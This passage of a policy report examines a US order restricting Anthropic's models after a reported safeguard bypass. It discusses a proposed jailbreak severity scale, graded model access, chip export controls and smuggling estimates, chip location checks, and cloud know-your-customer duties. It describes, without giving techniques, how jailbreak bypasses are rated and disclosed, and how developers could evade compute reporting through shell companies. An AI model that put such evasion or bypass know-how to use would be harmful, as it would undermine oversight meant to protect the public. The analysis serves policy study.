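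The disruption was large. Anthropic said the model was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses whose work stopped mid-task. Rozenshtein observes that cutting off Anthropic's foreign employees could also have excluded some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Nobody has published a careful estimate of the total harm. This much disruption might have been proportionate for a few days to a serious chance of a wide bypass, but it was out of proportion to the harm from the behaviour that Amazon had reported.

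The order most clearly fails the condition on law, review and an ending, and did so from the first day. Its legal theory was new, the letter gave no reasons, and the restriction had no end date. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same ability, what would lead the department to lift the control, who would decide, and whether the department had followed the public notice process that the law prescribes for controls on emerging technology. The order ended after 18 days through private negotiation, and Axios reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn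 that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

What officials knew on 12 June was enough to justify limiting Fable for a few days while CAISI tested it, but not an indefinite worldwide order against both models. Each test then weakened the case for continuing the order.

### A severity scale for bypasses

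The dispute arose partly because there was no agreed standard for judging how serious a bypass was. Amodei called this one narrow, while officials called it a national security threat. Anthropic therefore proposed a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system of this kind for new models generally. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

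The draft has four measures. The last column of the table shows roughly how they apply to the June bypass, based on the accounts of Anthropic and Moussouris.

| Measure | What earns a high score | The June bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user gets abilities well beyond existing tools, enough to speed up even experts | Low: much weaker models could do the same tasks |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low: it worked for one narrow kind of task |
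| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try, with little human effort | Fairly low: people still had to do much of the work |
| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known and available online | Uncertain: the report was private, but researchers had needed only days |

A score near the bottom of the scale would have supported a quick repair and made a shutdown very hard to defend. The two sides could also have argued about the score instead of Anthropic's attitude, which would have been more useful. CAISI could have determined the capability gain by giving the same tasks to other models, and the breadth by trying the technique on different kinds of attack.

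The scale might not have changed the decision, because it rates bypasses that someone has already found, and officials were also worried about future ones. The draft's measures do not settle who should assign the score or which score would justify a government order. Developers have an interest in low scores for their own products, so a body such as CAISI should do the scoring when a restriction depends on it. The measure of capability gain has the same weakness as other estimates of marginal risk, because the score falls as rival models become more dangerous.

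How a finding reaches the people who can act on it also matters. Anthropic has since opened a programme that lets anyone report a suspected bypass of Fable 5 without signing a secrecy agreement, and reporters can also warn other affected developers. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises this but notes that most developers still exclude bypasses from their reporting programmes. If Amazon's finding had gone to Anthropic's engineers and CAISI on the same day, rated on an agreed scale, cabinet officials might have had a test result before they had to decide.

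### Graded access as the milder choice

Developers limited access to their strongest models well before the government did. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages so that people could study each version before the next came out. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders in Project Glasswing. OpenAI set up Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security specialists access to GPT-5.5 on different terms from the public. It also created a separate GPT-5.5 Cyber.

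Anthropic kept this division when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations that do security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. A hospital can therefore use Fable 5.2 for ordinary work without proving its staff's identities to Anthropic, while a company that needs to test an exploit has to show why it needs to do so.

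Graded access wrongly refuses far fewer people than a shutdown does, and the government moved to a version of it on 26 June with its list of approved organisations for Mythos 5. But an approved organisation can be careless, and a single dishonest employee may be able to pass the model's capabilities on to outsiders. If the suspicion about Chinese access to Mythos was correct, that access was a failure of this kind. Providers therefore need to monitor approved users as well as choose them.

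RUSI asks who sets the access tiers, on what published criteria, and what people can do if they are denied access. So far companies have mostly set the tiers case by case, but in June Lutnick set one, with a list of names in an annex. Being on such a list is worth money, since an approved security firm can offer its clients something its competitors can't. An official or company that controls the list can use it to reward friends, even if nobody intends this at the start.

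Much as with licensing, the remedy is published criteria, written reasons for a refusal, and a prompt appeal to someone independent. The criteria should cover what an applicant has to protect and how it will secure its access, so that a small water utility has as good a chance as a large bank. RUSI adds principles from ordinary computer security, such as giving people only the access they need, for only as long as they need it. It also reports that some researchers don't know what kind of access they have. This matters for safety because a tester who unknowingly has a filtered version may report that a model lacks an ability it has.

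### Defenders outside the United States

When Fable 5 returned worldwide, Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* described EU access to Mythos 5 as unclear. Anthropic said it was working with the government to include its other partners at home and abroad. The suspension of Mythos 5, the more useful model, therefore lasted longer than 18 days for foreign security teams.

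The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. RUSI reports that a group of British companies including BAE Systems has announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", while the European Commission has proposed measures to build up Europe's own computing infrastructure and tools.

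Woodward and Rogoyski compare restrictions on AI access with US control of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility helped persuade Europe, Russia and China to build or revive their own systems, at a total cost of tens of billions of dollars. Most countries can't respond to AI restrictions in the same way. The cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the relevant computing power, so a government that spends heavily on its own model may still end up well behind.

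Poorer countries are more likely to turn to open-weight models. Even Singapore, a rich country, already bases its national programme on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that American restrictions may push more countries towards Chinese AI. That would make it harder for the United States to watch for misuse. The countries that switched would still depend partly on China, which could keep its next generation of models at home, although any weights they had already downloaded would continue to work.

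Countries with weak defences may need the best tools most. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of Costa Rica, which declared a national emergency in 2022 after ransomware attacks on its government. Engineers there and elsewhere use much of the same software as Americans, so the flaws they find and report can be fixed for people in the United States too. Excluding them from a defensive programme makes sense only if the added risk of leaks outweighs the benefit of the flaws they would find.

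Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access. A useful guarantee would promise national cyber emergency teams a place in the graded scheme and require notice before a withdrawal, with a short exception for real emergencies. It would also need to specify what users get in the meantime, such as an older model that can take over their work. After June, foreign governments would still doubt such a promise, but they could cite it when officials in Washington were deciding whom to cut off.

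### When a temporary limit makes sense

The case for suspending access is strongest when officials have a credible report of a serious bypass but don't yet know how serious it is. In an invented example, they think there is a 10% chance that a bypass has unlocked a model's full hacking abilities. If it has, attackers will do $1 billion of damage a day, and a shutdown would prevent half of it. The shutdown would cost $40 million a day.

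| | Chance that the bypass is serious | Expected harm avoided, per day | Cost, per day | Net result, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10% | $50 million | $40 million | gain of $10 million |
| After tests that find little | 1% | $5 million | $40 million | loss of $35 million |
| After tests that confirm the danger | 90% | $450 million | $40 million | gain of $410 million |

A three-day shutdown before the tests are finished gains $30 million. If the tests find little, keeping the model offline for another 15 days loses $525 million. The uncertainty that initially justified the shutdown therefore doesn't justify continuing it once someone could have resolved that uncertainty.

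Before imposing an emergency limit, an authority should have evidence that the bypass gives attackers something they can't readily get elsewhere, and reason to think they could use it before the developer fixes the bypass. If the provider can separate the dangerous abilities from the rest of the model, the limit should cover only those abilities. It should expire after a few days unless the authority produces new evidence. The authority should state at the start which test results would end the limit.

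Several things have to happen during those days:

- Government testers reproduce the finding and try the same tasks on weaker and open-weight models.
- The developer gets the full report at once and builds a filter, with its foreign engineers still at work.
- Vetted defenders keep their access, including those in allied countries, unless there is evidence against them in particular.
- The authority gives its reasons in confidence to the developer and to a judge or another independent reviewer.
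- The provider tells customers which older model they can use and when to expect the next decision.

The authority also has to judge the new filter against the danger it is meant to remove. If the authority demanded a model whose safeguards nobody could ever bypass, the temporary limit would become permanent. A realistic condition for restoring access is a filter that stops the known bypass method, with monitoring to detect new ones.

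## Export controls on chips

Export rules suit chips better than access to hosted models, because chips are physical objects that must be shipped. But a ban on chip sales works slowly. A provider can switch off a hosted model within hours, while a buyer cut off from new chips keeps the ones it has and loses ground over years, as those chips age and rivals buy newer ones.

### Why governments can control chips

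A handful of companies design advanced AI chips, manufacture them and supply the factory equipment, so a rule that binds those companies covers nearly the whole supply. Developers also need chips in great numbers, which makes large-scale smuggling difficult. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, usually comes in servers that hold eight chips and weigh about 130 kilograms. Smuggling 50,000 H100s would mean moving more than 6,000 servers, weighing about 800 tonnes in total, and then finding a building with enough electricity to run them.

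The advantage disappears for small quantities. A few chips can run a finished model, and they fit in the back of a van.

### How the US rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricts chips based on their performance. Its main measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Since October 2023, chips that score 4,800 or more have been controlled. Chips with high performance density (performance relative to chip area) can be controlled at scores as low as 1,600, and less dense chips at scores as low as 2,400. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers with a score of 2,368 and a density low enough to avoid the 1,600 threshold.

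An export control that limits one measure of a chip's performance leaves other measures unrestricted. The H20 is slow at training models, but it moves data in and out of memory faster than an H100, which makes it good at running models that are already trained.

A seller needs a licence to send a controlled chip to China or to other countries under a US arms embargo, and BIS decides which applications it will normally refuse. These rules also apply to chips from foreign factories that use American technology, including TSMC's in Taiwan.

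BIS also restricts the machines, software and American staff that Chinese factories could use to make advanced chips themselves. These limits depend on allies' cooperation, because the toolmaker ASML is Dutch and other important ones are Japanese. The Netherlands and Japan added their own controls in 2023.

### From October 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts chips that are both fast and quick to exchange data with other chips, and the machines for making them |
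| October 2023 | BIS drops the data-exchange test, which Nvidia had met by slowing the connections on its A800 and H800 chips |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chipmakers need |
| April to July 2025 | BIS requires licences for the H20, then the administration agrees to grant them |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | The administration opens the way for sales of the H200, a stronger relative of the H100 |
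| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for five more countries and for some data centres that serve Chinese customers |

The gap that BIS closed in 2023 had allowed Nvidia to sell H800 chips legally. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model, the basis for R1.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for these sales case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The policy covers chips that score below 21,000 on BIS's measure of processing performance and have limited memory bandwidth, including the H200 but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, and a company may not send China more than half the volume it sells to American customers. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going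 on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated in November that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the policy.

The November rule, by contrast, tightened controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that since 19 November sellers have needed licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt. A 2025 rule that would extend controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies remains on hold until 10 January 2027 under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

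Congress wants to go further, through three bills attached to the annual defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act, as its sponsors introduced it in 2025, would require location checks on exported chips.
- The Match Act targets sales of chipmaking equipment by companies such as ASML.

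The measures entered the defence bill in July, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's objection. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. By 6 December leaders of both chambers had agreed to include all three bills, but Congress had not yet passed the package. On 9 December The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version contained the bills and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

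### Three aims that need different rules

Chip controls have at least three purposes, though supporters often defend them as if they had only one. A rule that serves one purpose can work against another.

| Aim | What would count as success | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Denying military use | Armed forces and their suppliers can't get good chips even in small numbers, or get them late and at great cost | A military laboratory buys what it needs through a middleman |
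| Keeping a lead | Chinese developers have much less computing power than they would have had, and dangerous abilities reach them later | Smuggled, rented and home-made chips fill most of the gap |
| Gaining leverage for safety rules | Governments know where most large clusters are and can make further supply depend on safety conditions | Large clusters stand in places no inspector knows of, or China no longer needs foreign chips |

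The military aim is the hardest to achieve, because a military can do a lot with a few servers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers, which is far too few to train a frontier model but more than enough to run an open-weight one.

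Using chip sales to win safety conditions can conflict with protecting the US lead in AI, because a country that can't buy any chips has nothing to lose by refusing those conditions. Barnett also warns that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, so a strict ban with weak enforcement could leave governments knowing less about where chips are. If safety leverage were the main aim, the United States might sell more chips and ask for more in return. The January licence policy allows more sales and collects information about customers and volumes, but it doesn't require buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

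### How many chips get through

Researchers can't count smuggled chips directly, so they work from known cases. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers modelled two routes, one in which shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and another in which a cloud company in a third country buys large numbers and sends some of them on. They set ranges for unknowns such as the number of fronts and the size of orders, drew values at random thousands of times, and reported the spread of results. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces.

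Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher and more recent estimate. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A newer chip counts as several H100s. The median would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. First, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles. These sellers are fairly easy to find because Chinese law doesn't forbid the trade. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

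The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The second method borrows from the CNAS model, and both rely partly on the same news stories. The first also depends on a guess that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of the diverted chips. Its total would be eight times as high with a detection rate of 10% as with one of 80%. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the alleged total. Prosecutors accuse people at Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China.

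Trade records provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on court cases. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that pass through a port without counting as exports, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the total in early December much higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That would be roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling.

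This evidence suggests that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips, but it doesn't show whether the total is closer to 300,000 or well over a million. Policy should not depend on which figure is right.

### The Megaspeed allegations

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that rented Nvidia chips in South-East Asia to Chinese customers, which US rules generally allowed at the time. Grunewald, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, writes that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000.

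US prosecutors are looking into whether Megaspeed took part in smuggling, and the company denies wrongdoing. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it hasn't published a count. On 8 December, CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* reported a federal indictment alleging that the head of a Chinese electronics company conspired to divert servers. No court has yet ruled on the charge.

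If Nvidia's later statement is right, the total for Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions falls from about 280,000 H100-equivalents to about 170,000. Epoch AI's overall estimate would fall by much less, because it already allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. Either way, Nvidia needed months and a government request to locate a third of Megaspeed's chips.

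### The gap in computing power

Estimates of China's computing power differ mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about an eighth of the world total, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use through the cloud. If the United States and China together have about 90% of the total, as Woodward and Rogoyski report, ChinaTalk's estimate implies that the American share is roughly six times the Chinese one.

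The gap in production is far wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei's output could drop from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who supports strict controls, cites a lower figure from the Institute for Progress of 1 to 2% of total American output in 2026.

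Chinese developers have more computing power than domestic chip production alone would provide because they also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips. US decisions about sales and enforcement therefore still make a large difference. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* cites an estimate that the American advantage would be between 21-fold and 49-fold if no American chips went to China.

Chinese developers complain of chip shortages. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip bans were a bigger problem for the company than money. In late 2025, DeepSeek's paper on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge to having less computing power for training. Around the same time, Tencent told investors that it had spent less than planned because it couldn't get enough AI chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers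 used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Developers have some reason to exaggerate, since a shortage excuses a weaker model and helps them ask for state support. Tencent's statement is harder to dismiss, because a listed company can face legal action for misleading investors.

### Why the models stay close

Opponents of controls point out that the best Chinese open-weight models are only a few months behind the best American ones. They argue that the gap would be much wider if controls worked.

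But a developer with much less computing power than a rival can be only slightly behind in ability, because training keeps getting more efficient. The estimates Barnett collected range from a threefold to a 60-fold gain in efficiency each year. At the fastest rate, a developer with an eighth of a rival's computing power could match the rival's model after about six months. At the slowest, it would take almost two years. Distillation and published research shorten the wait further. Chinese developers could therefore be only a few months behind even if export controls have denied them most of the chips they wanted.

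Comparing the best models also leaves out how many people and AI agents can use them. Once a model can do useful research or find software flaws, a country with six times the computing power can run about six times as many copies of it. The number of copies may matter more for security than a small difference in benchmark scores, and it becomes more important as agents take over more of the work.

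The gap in computing power between American and Chinese companies doesn't prove that export controls work, because American companies would outspend Chinese ones even without controls. Suppose Chinese companies would have had 5 million H100-equivalents without controls and have 2.8 million with them. The controls have then denied them 2.2 million. If American companies double their own purchases, the gap widens, but the controls have had no further effect. That effect is the difference between what China has and what it would have had without controls, and nobody can observe the second figure. A wide gap also doesn't serve the controls' military aim, because a few servers may be enough for military use.

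### China's own chip industry and American sales

The most serious argument against the controls is that they give Chinese chipmakers a protected market at home. Before October 2022, a Chinese AI company had little reason to buy a worse domestic chip with unreliable software. Now it may have no choice, and its purchases fund Huawei's next generation of chips. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Chinese companies had 41% of the country's market for AI servers in 2025 and Nvidia had 55%, down from about 95% in 2022. Nvidia also took a charge of about $4.5 billion after the US government restricted exports of its H20 chip in April 2025. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, makes the industry's argument that the new bills would damage American chipmakers.

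The market shares are evidence that buyers have switched, but when chips are in short supply, they give little indication of how many China can make. Chinese factories still can't get the best machines, and memory is scarce. CNAS counted 22 notable models developed entirely in China by early 2025 whose hardware was public, and only two had used Chinese chips.

China was trying to replace foreign chips well before 2022, and it didn't stop when the United States relaxed its rules. After the United States allowed sales of H20 chips again in July 2025, the Chinese government restricted imports of them. More American sales would probably slow Huawei a little, but Chinese officials can limit those sales whenever they think domestic chips are good enough.

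A ban on exporting finished chips to China increases demand for Chinese-made ones, so it is much riskier without a ban on chipmaking machines, which limits how many chips Chinese factories can supply. The machines are also hard to smuggle, since an advanced lithography system is enormous and depends on its maker's engineers for repairs.

As long as buyers elsewhere want every advanced chip that Nvidia can get made, most of the chips it can't sell to China will go to someone else, so its lasting loss from export controls is smaller than the value of the lost Chinese orders. If supply catches up with demand, the cost of the controls will rise.

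### Chip controls and the six conditions

Whether export controls meet the harm condition depends on their aim. Military use and large-scale cyberattacks are grave harms to others. A commercial lead for American companies doesn't prevent any such harm by itself, so anyone who defends controls as a way to stay ahead has to explain what the lead will protect people from. A good answer would be that it gives defenders a few months to repair software.

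Chips add to these dangers only indirectly. Most are used to answer customers' questions, recommend videos or help people write code, and a ban denies them to Chinese hospitals as well as weapons laboratories. The added risk is clearest for very large clusters of the newest chips, which can train frontier models and run large numbers of attack agents.

Even after substitution, the controls probably still reduce China's computing power a good deal, since its companies would otherwise have little apparent reason to complain of shortages or pay smugglers' prices. The evidence on military use is much weaker.

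The controls also burden companies outside the dispute. Since November, a Brazilian or Malaysian company has needed a licence for chips that an American-owned competitor in the same country can receive without one. The rule covers these companies because smugglers use their countries to move chips.

The controls are weakest on review and expiry. None of the main rules has an expiry date tied to evidence, and the 18 months in the AI Overwatch Act are a minimum. The US government restricted the H20 chip as a security risk in April 2025, then agreed in July, during trade talks, to allow its sale. The government's 25% share of the proceeds from H200 sales also casts doubt on the security rationale, because a payment to the Treasury doesn't make a chip less useful to a foreign army. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a middle path between a transactional approach and robust enforcement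 as more likely than either. Bargaining may be good trade policy, but it doesn't show companies or courts what standard a restriction is meant to meet.

This evidence best supports limits on chipmaking machines and on bulk sales of the newest chips. The case for licensing requirements that cover whole countries is weaker, particularly if a narrower measure could catch the same smugglers.

### Location checks on chips

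CNAS recommends that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip isn't in China, and that BIS require periodic proof as a condition of export licences. One method measures how long a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

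A smuggler can delay an answer, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The weak point is the key, because someone who extracts it from the chip can leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer in the chip's place. A congested network can also delay an answer, so a slow answer should lead to an inspection rather than directly to a penalty.

Such checks would be most useful against bulk diversion. If 50,000 of a customer's 136,000 chips were missing, a check on ten chosen at random would have a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip. Honest owners would clear themselves in seconds, and the seller could stop further deliveries to anyone who failed.

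Location checks would not affect chips already in China, or Chinese companies that use chips in Malaysia over the internet, whether legally or not. Small-scale buyers could still disconnect a few chips and report them broken. The checks also raise a question of trust. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A check that only reports a rough distance is easier to defend than a remote off switch, which an attacker could also use.

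Enforcement would still need inspectors to follow up failed location checks. CNAS calculated that smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases were more than double BIS's annual budget for enforcing export controls. More inspectors and a location check would cost far less than the sales lost to a wider ban, and would let BIS drop the licence requirement for buyers in Malaysia or Brazil who can show where their chips are.

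## Duties and pressure on cloud and model providers

A company that can't buy restricted chips may be able to rent them. A Chinese developer that pays for time on a cluster in Malaysia can run the same computations as one that owns the cluster, and no chip has to enter China. A government that wants to stop this has to act through the cluster's owner.

Cloud providers are well placed to enforce restrictions on frontier AI. Five companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, they know who pays them, and they can cut a customer off at once, which a chip seller can't do after delivery. Governments have long used banks in a similar way to fight money laundering. Drawing on that model, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who rent enough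 computing power to develop a frontier model, and report high-risk cases to the government. They argued that this would be more precise than a ban on chip sales, because a provider can stop one customer and keep serving the rest. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and seven co-authors, proposed that providers protect models and data, keep records, verify what customers say about their work, and enforce rules.

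### What a provider can see

A cloud provider knows the name on the account, how the customer pays, and how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It can use the number of chips and the hours to estimate the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed. It can also measure how much power the chips draw and how much data they exchange. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly for weeks, whereas the load from a chatbot rises and falls through the day as people use it.

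A cloud provider usually can't see the content of a customer's work, such as the training data, the code or the finished model's abilities, because contracts and privacy law restrict its access and customers can encrypt their files. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft checked its own business records without opening the customer's files. It found evidence for parts of the report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands, and disabled some of the services. Microsoft could tell how much the customer stored and where, but journalists were the ones who found out what the files contained.

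A model provider can normally see how its model is used, because requests and answers pass through its systems. It may lose that view when someone else runs the model. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a special version of Anthropic's Claude through partner companies' platforms. Anthropic could not directly see that use and had no technical means of enforcing its terms, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

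### Duties from light to heavy

| Duty | What it can achieve | Main danger to honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep records of who rented what | Helps investigators after an attack | Leaks, or use of the records for other purposes |
| Check the identity of customers and their owners | Exposes clumsy fronts and puts a real name in the records | Delay and loss of anonymity |
| Report very large training runs | Warns officials before the model exists | Exposure of business plans |
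| Refuse service | Makes an adversary look for another supplier | Refusal by mistake |
| Shut off an existing customer | Interrupts the work at once | Loss of the files, websites and products that depend on the account |

Records, identity checks and reports need only a plausible concern to justify them, while refusals and shut-offs need evidence about the particular customer.

These duties do little about small-scale work. A criminal group that rents a single eight-chip server to run an open-weight model looks like thousands of other customers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Reporting duties therefore suit large training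 runs and large fleets of AI agents. For smaller customers, their main benefit is a record that helps after a crime.

### American rules since 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer whose rented computing power could be used to train a large model useful for cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was based on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation didn't affect the earlier order behind the identity requirement, but the department appears never to have issued a final rule.

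Later measures used export law instead. Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, cloud companies had to treat training a model with controlled weights for a customer based in certain countries as a warning sign. The government soon abandoned that rule. When it reopened sales of H200 chips to China a year later, it put the duty on the buyers. The Federal Register (2026) rule requires the final recipient to use "rigorous Know Your Customer" procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. In practice, a Chinese company must turn away other Chinese companies on Washington's behalf, and American officials would struggle to check whether it does.

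Congress has considered both a strict and a light approach. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled chips. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes a sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, saying the bill gives companies "the legal clarity they need". That clarity would help companies that already want to report, but careless companies would still not have to.

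In November a BIS rule reached many of the same customers without a new law. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) links the rule to Megaspeed's suspected sales of remote access to Chinese companies.

The rule still controls the supply of chips. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million on BIS's performance scale, or about 760 H100s.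 At the rate of useful work assumed earlier for training, 760 chips would need about ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers customers using far too little computing power to train a frontier model, though 760 chips can run many copies of a finished one.

Under export law, deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge, so data centre operators who want these chips have good reason to find out who owns their customers. The rule may achieve part of what the 2024 proposal was meant to do. But it appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent machines in Virginia.

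### Splitting one training run

Suppose a cloud provider must report any customer that uses at least 10^26 operations on its chips. A customer wants to train a model with that many operations, which takes 100,000 chips about 29 days. It sets up five shell companies, and each rents 20,000 chips from a different provider. Each provider sees only 2 × 10^25 operations, so none has to report.

Splitting the run across five clusters means they have to keep combining their training updates over connections much slower than those inside one building. Developers know ways to do this less often, but each provider would still see its customer exchange a lot of data with outside machines at regular intervals. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the run also costs about $139 million, which somebody has to move through five sets of accounts. Scher suggests that intelligence agencies could use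 financial records to find chip rentals.

Lowering the reporting threshold makes it harder for a developer to avoid being reported by splitting its computing among shell companies. The developer would need at least 11 shell companies if providers had to report any customer above 10^25 operations, and over 130 if they had to report anyone using more than 760 chips. But lower thresholds also cover more legitimate customers, and the reports accomplish little unless a single office adds them up, because competing cloud companies can't see one another's customer lists.

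Under the November rule, a developer that can hide its Chinese parent doesn't need to split its training run, because the licence requirement depends on where the parent is based. Checking who really owns and funds a customer is therefore more valuable than lowering the threshold. Even good checks don't help if the customer goes to a provider that no cooperating government can regulate.

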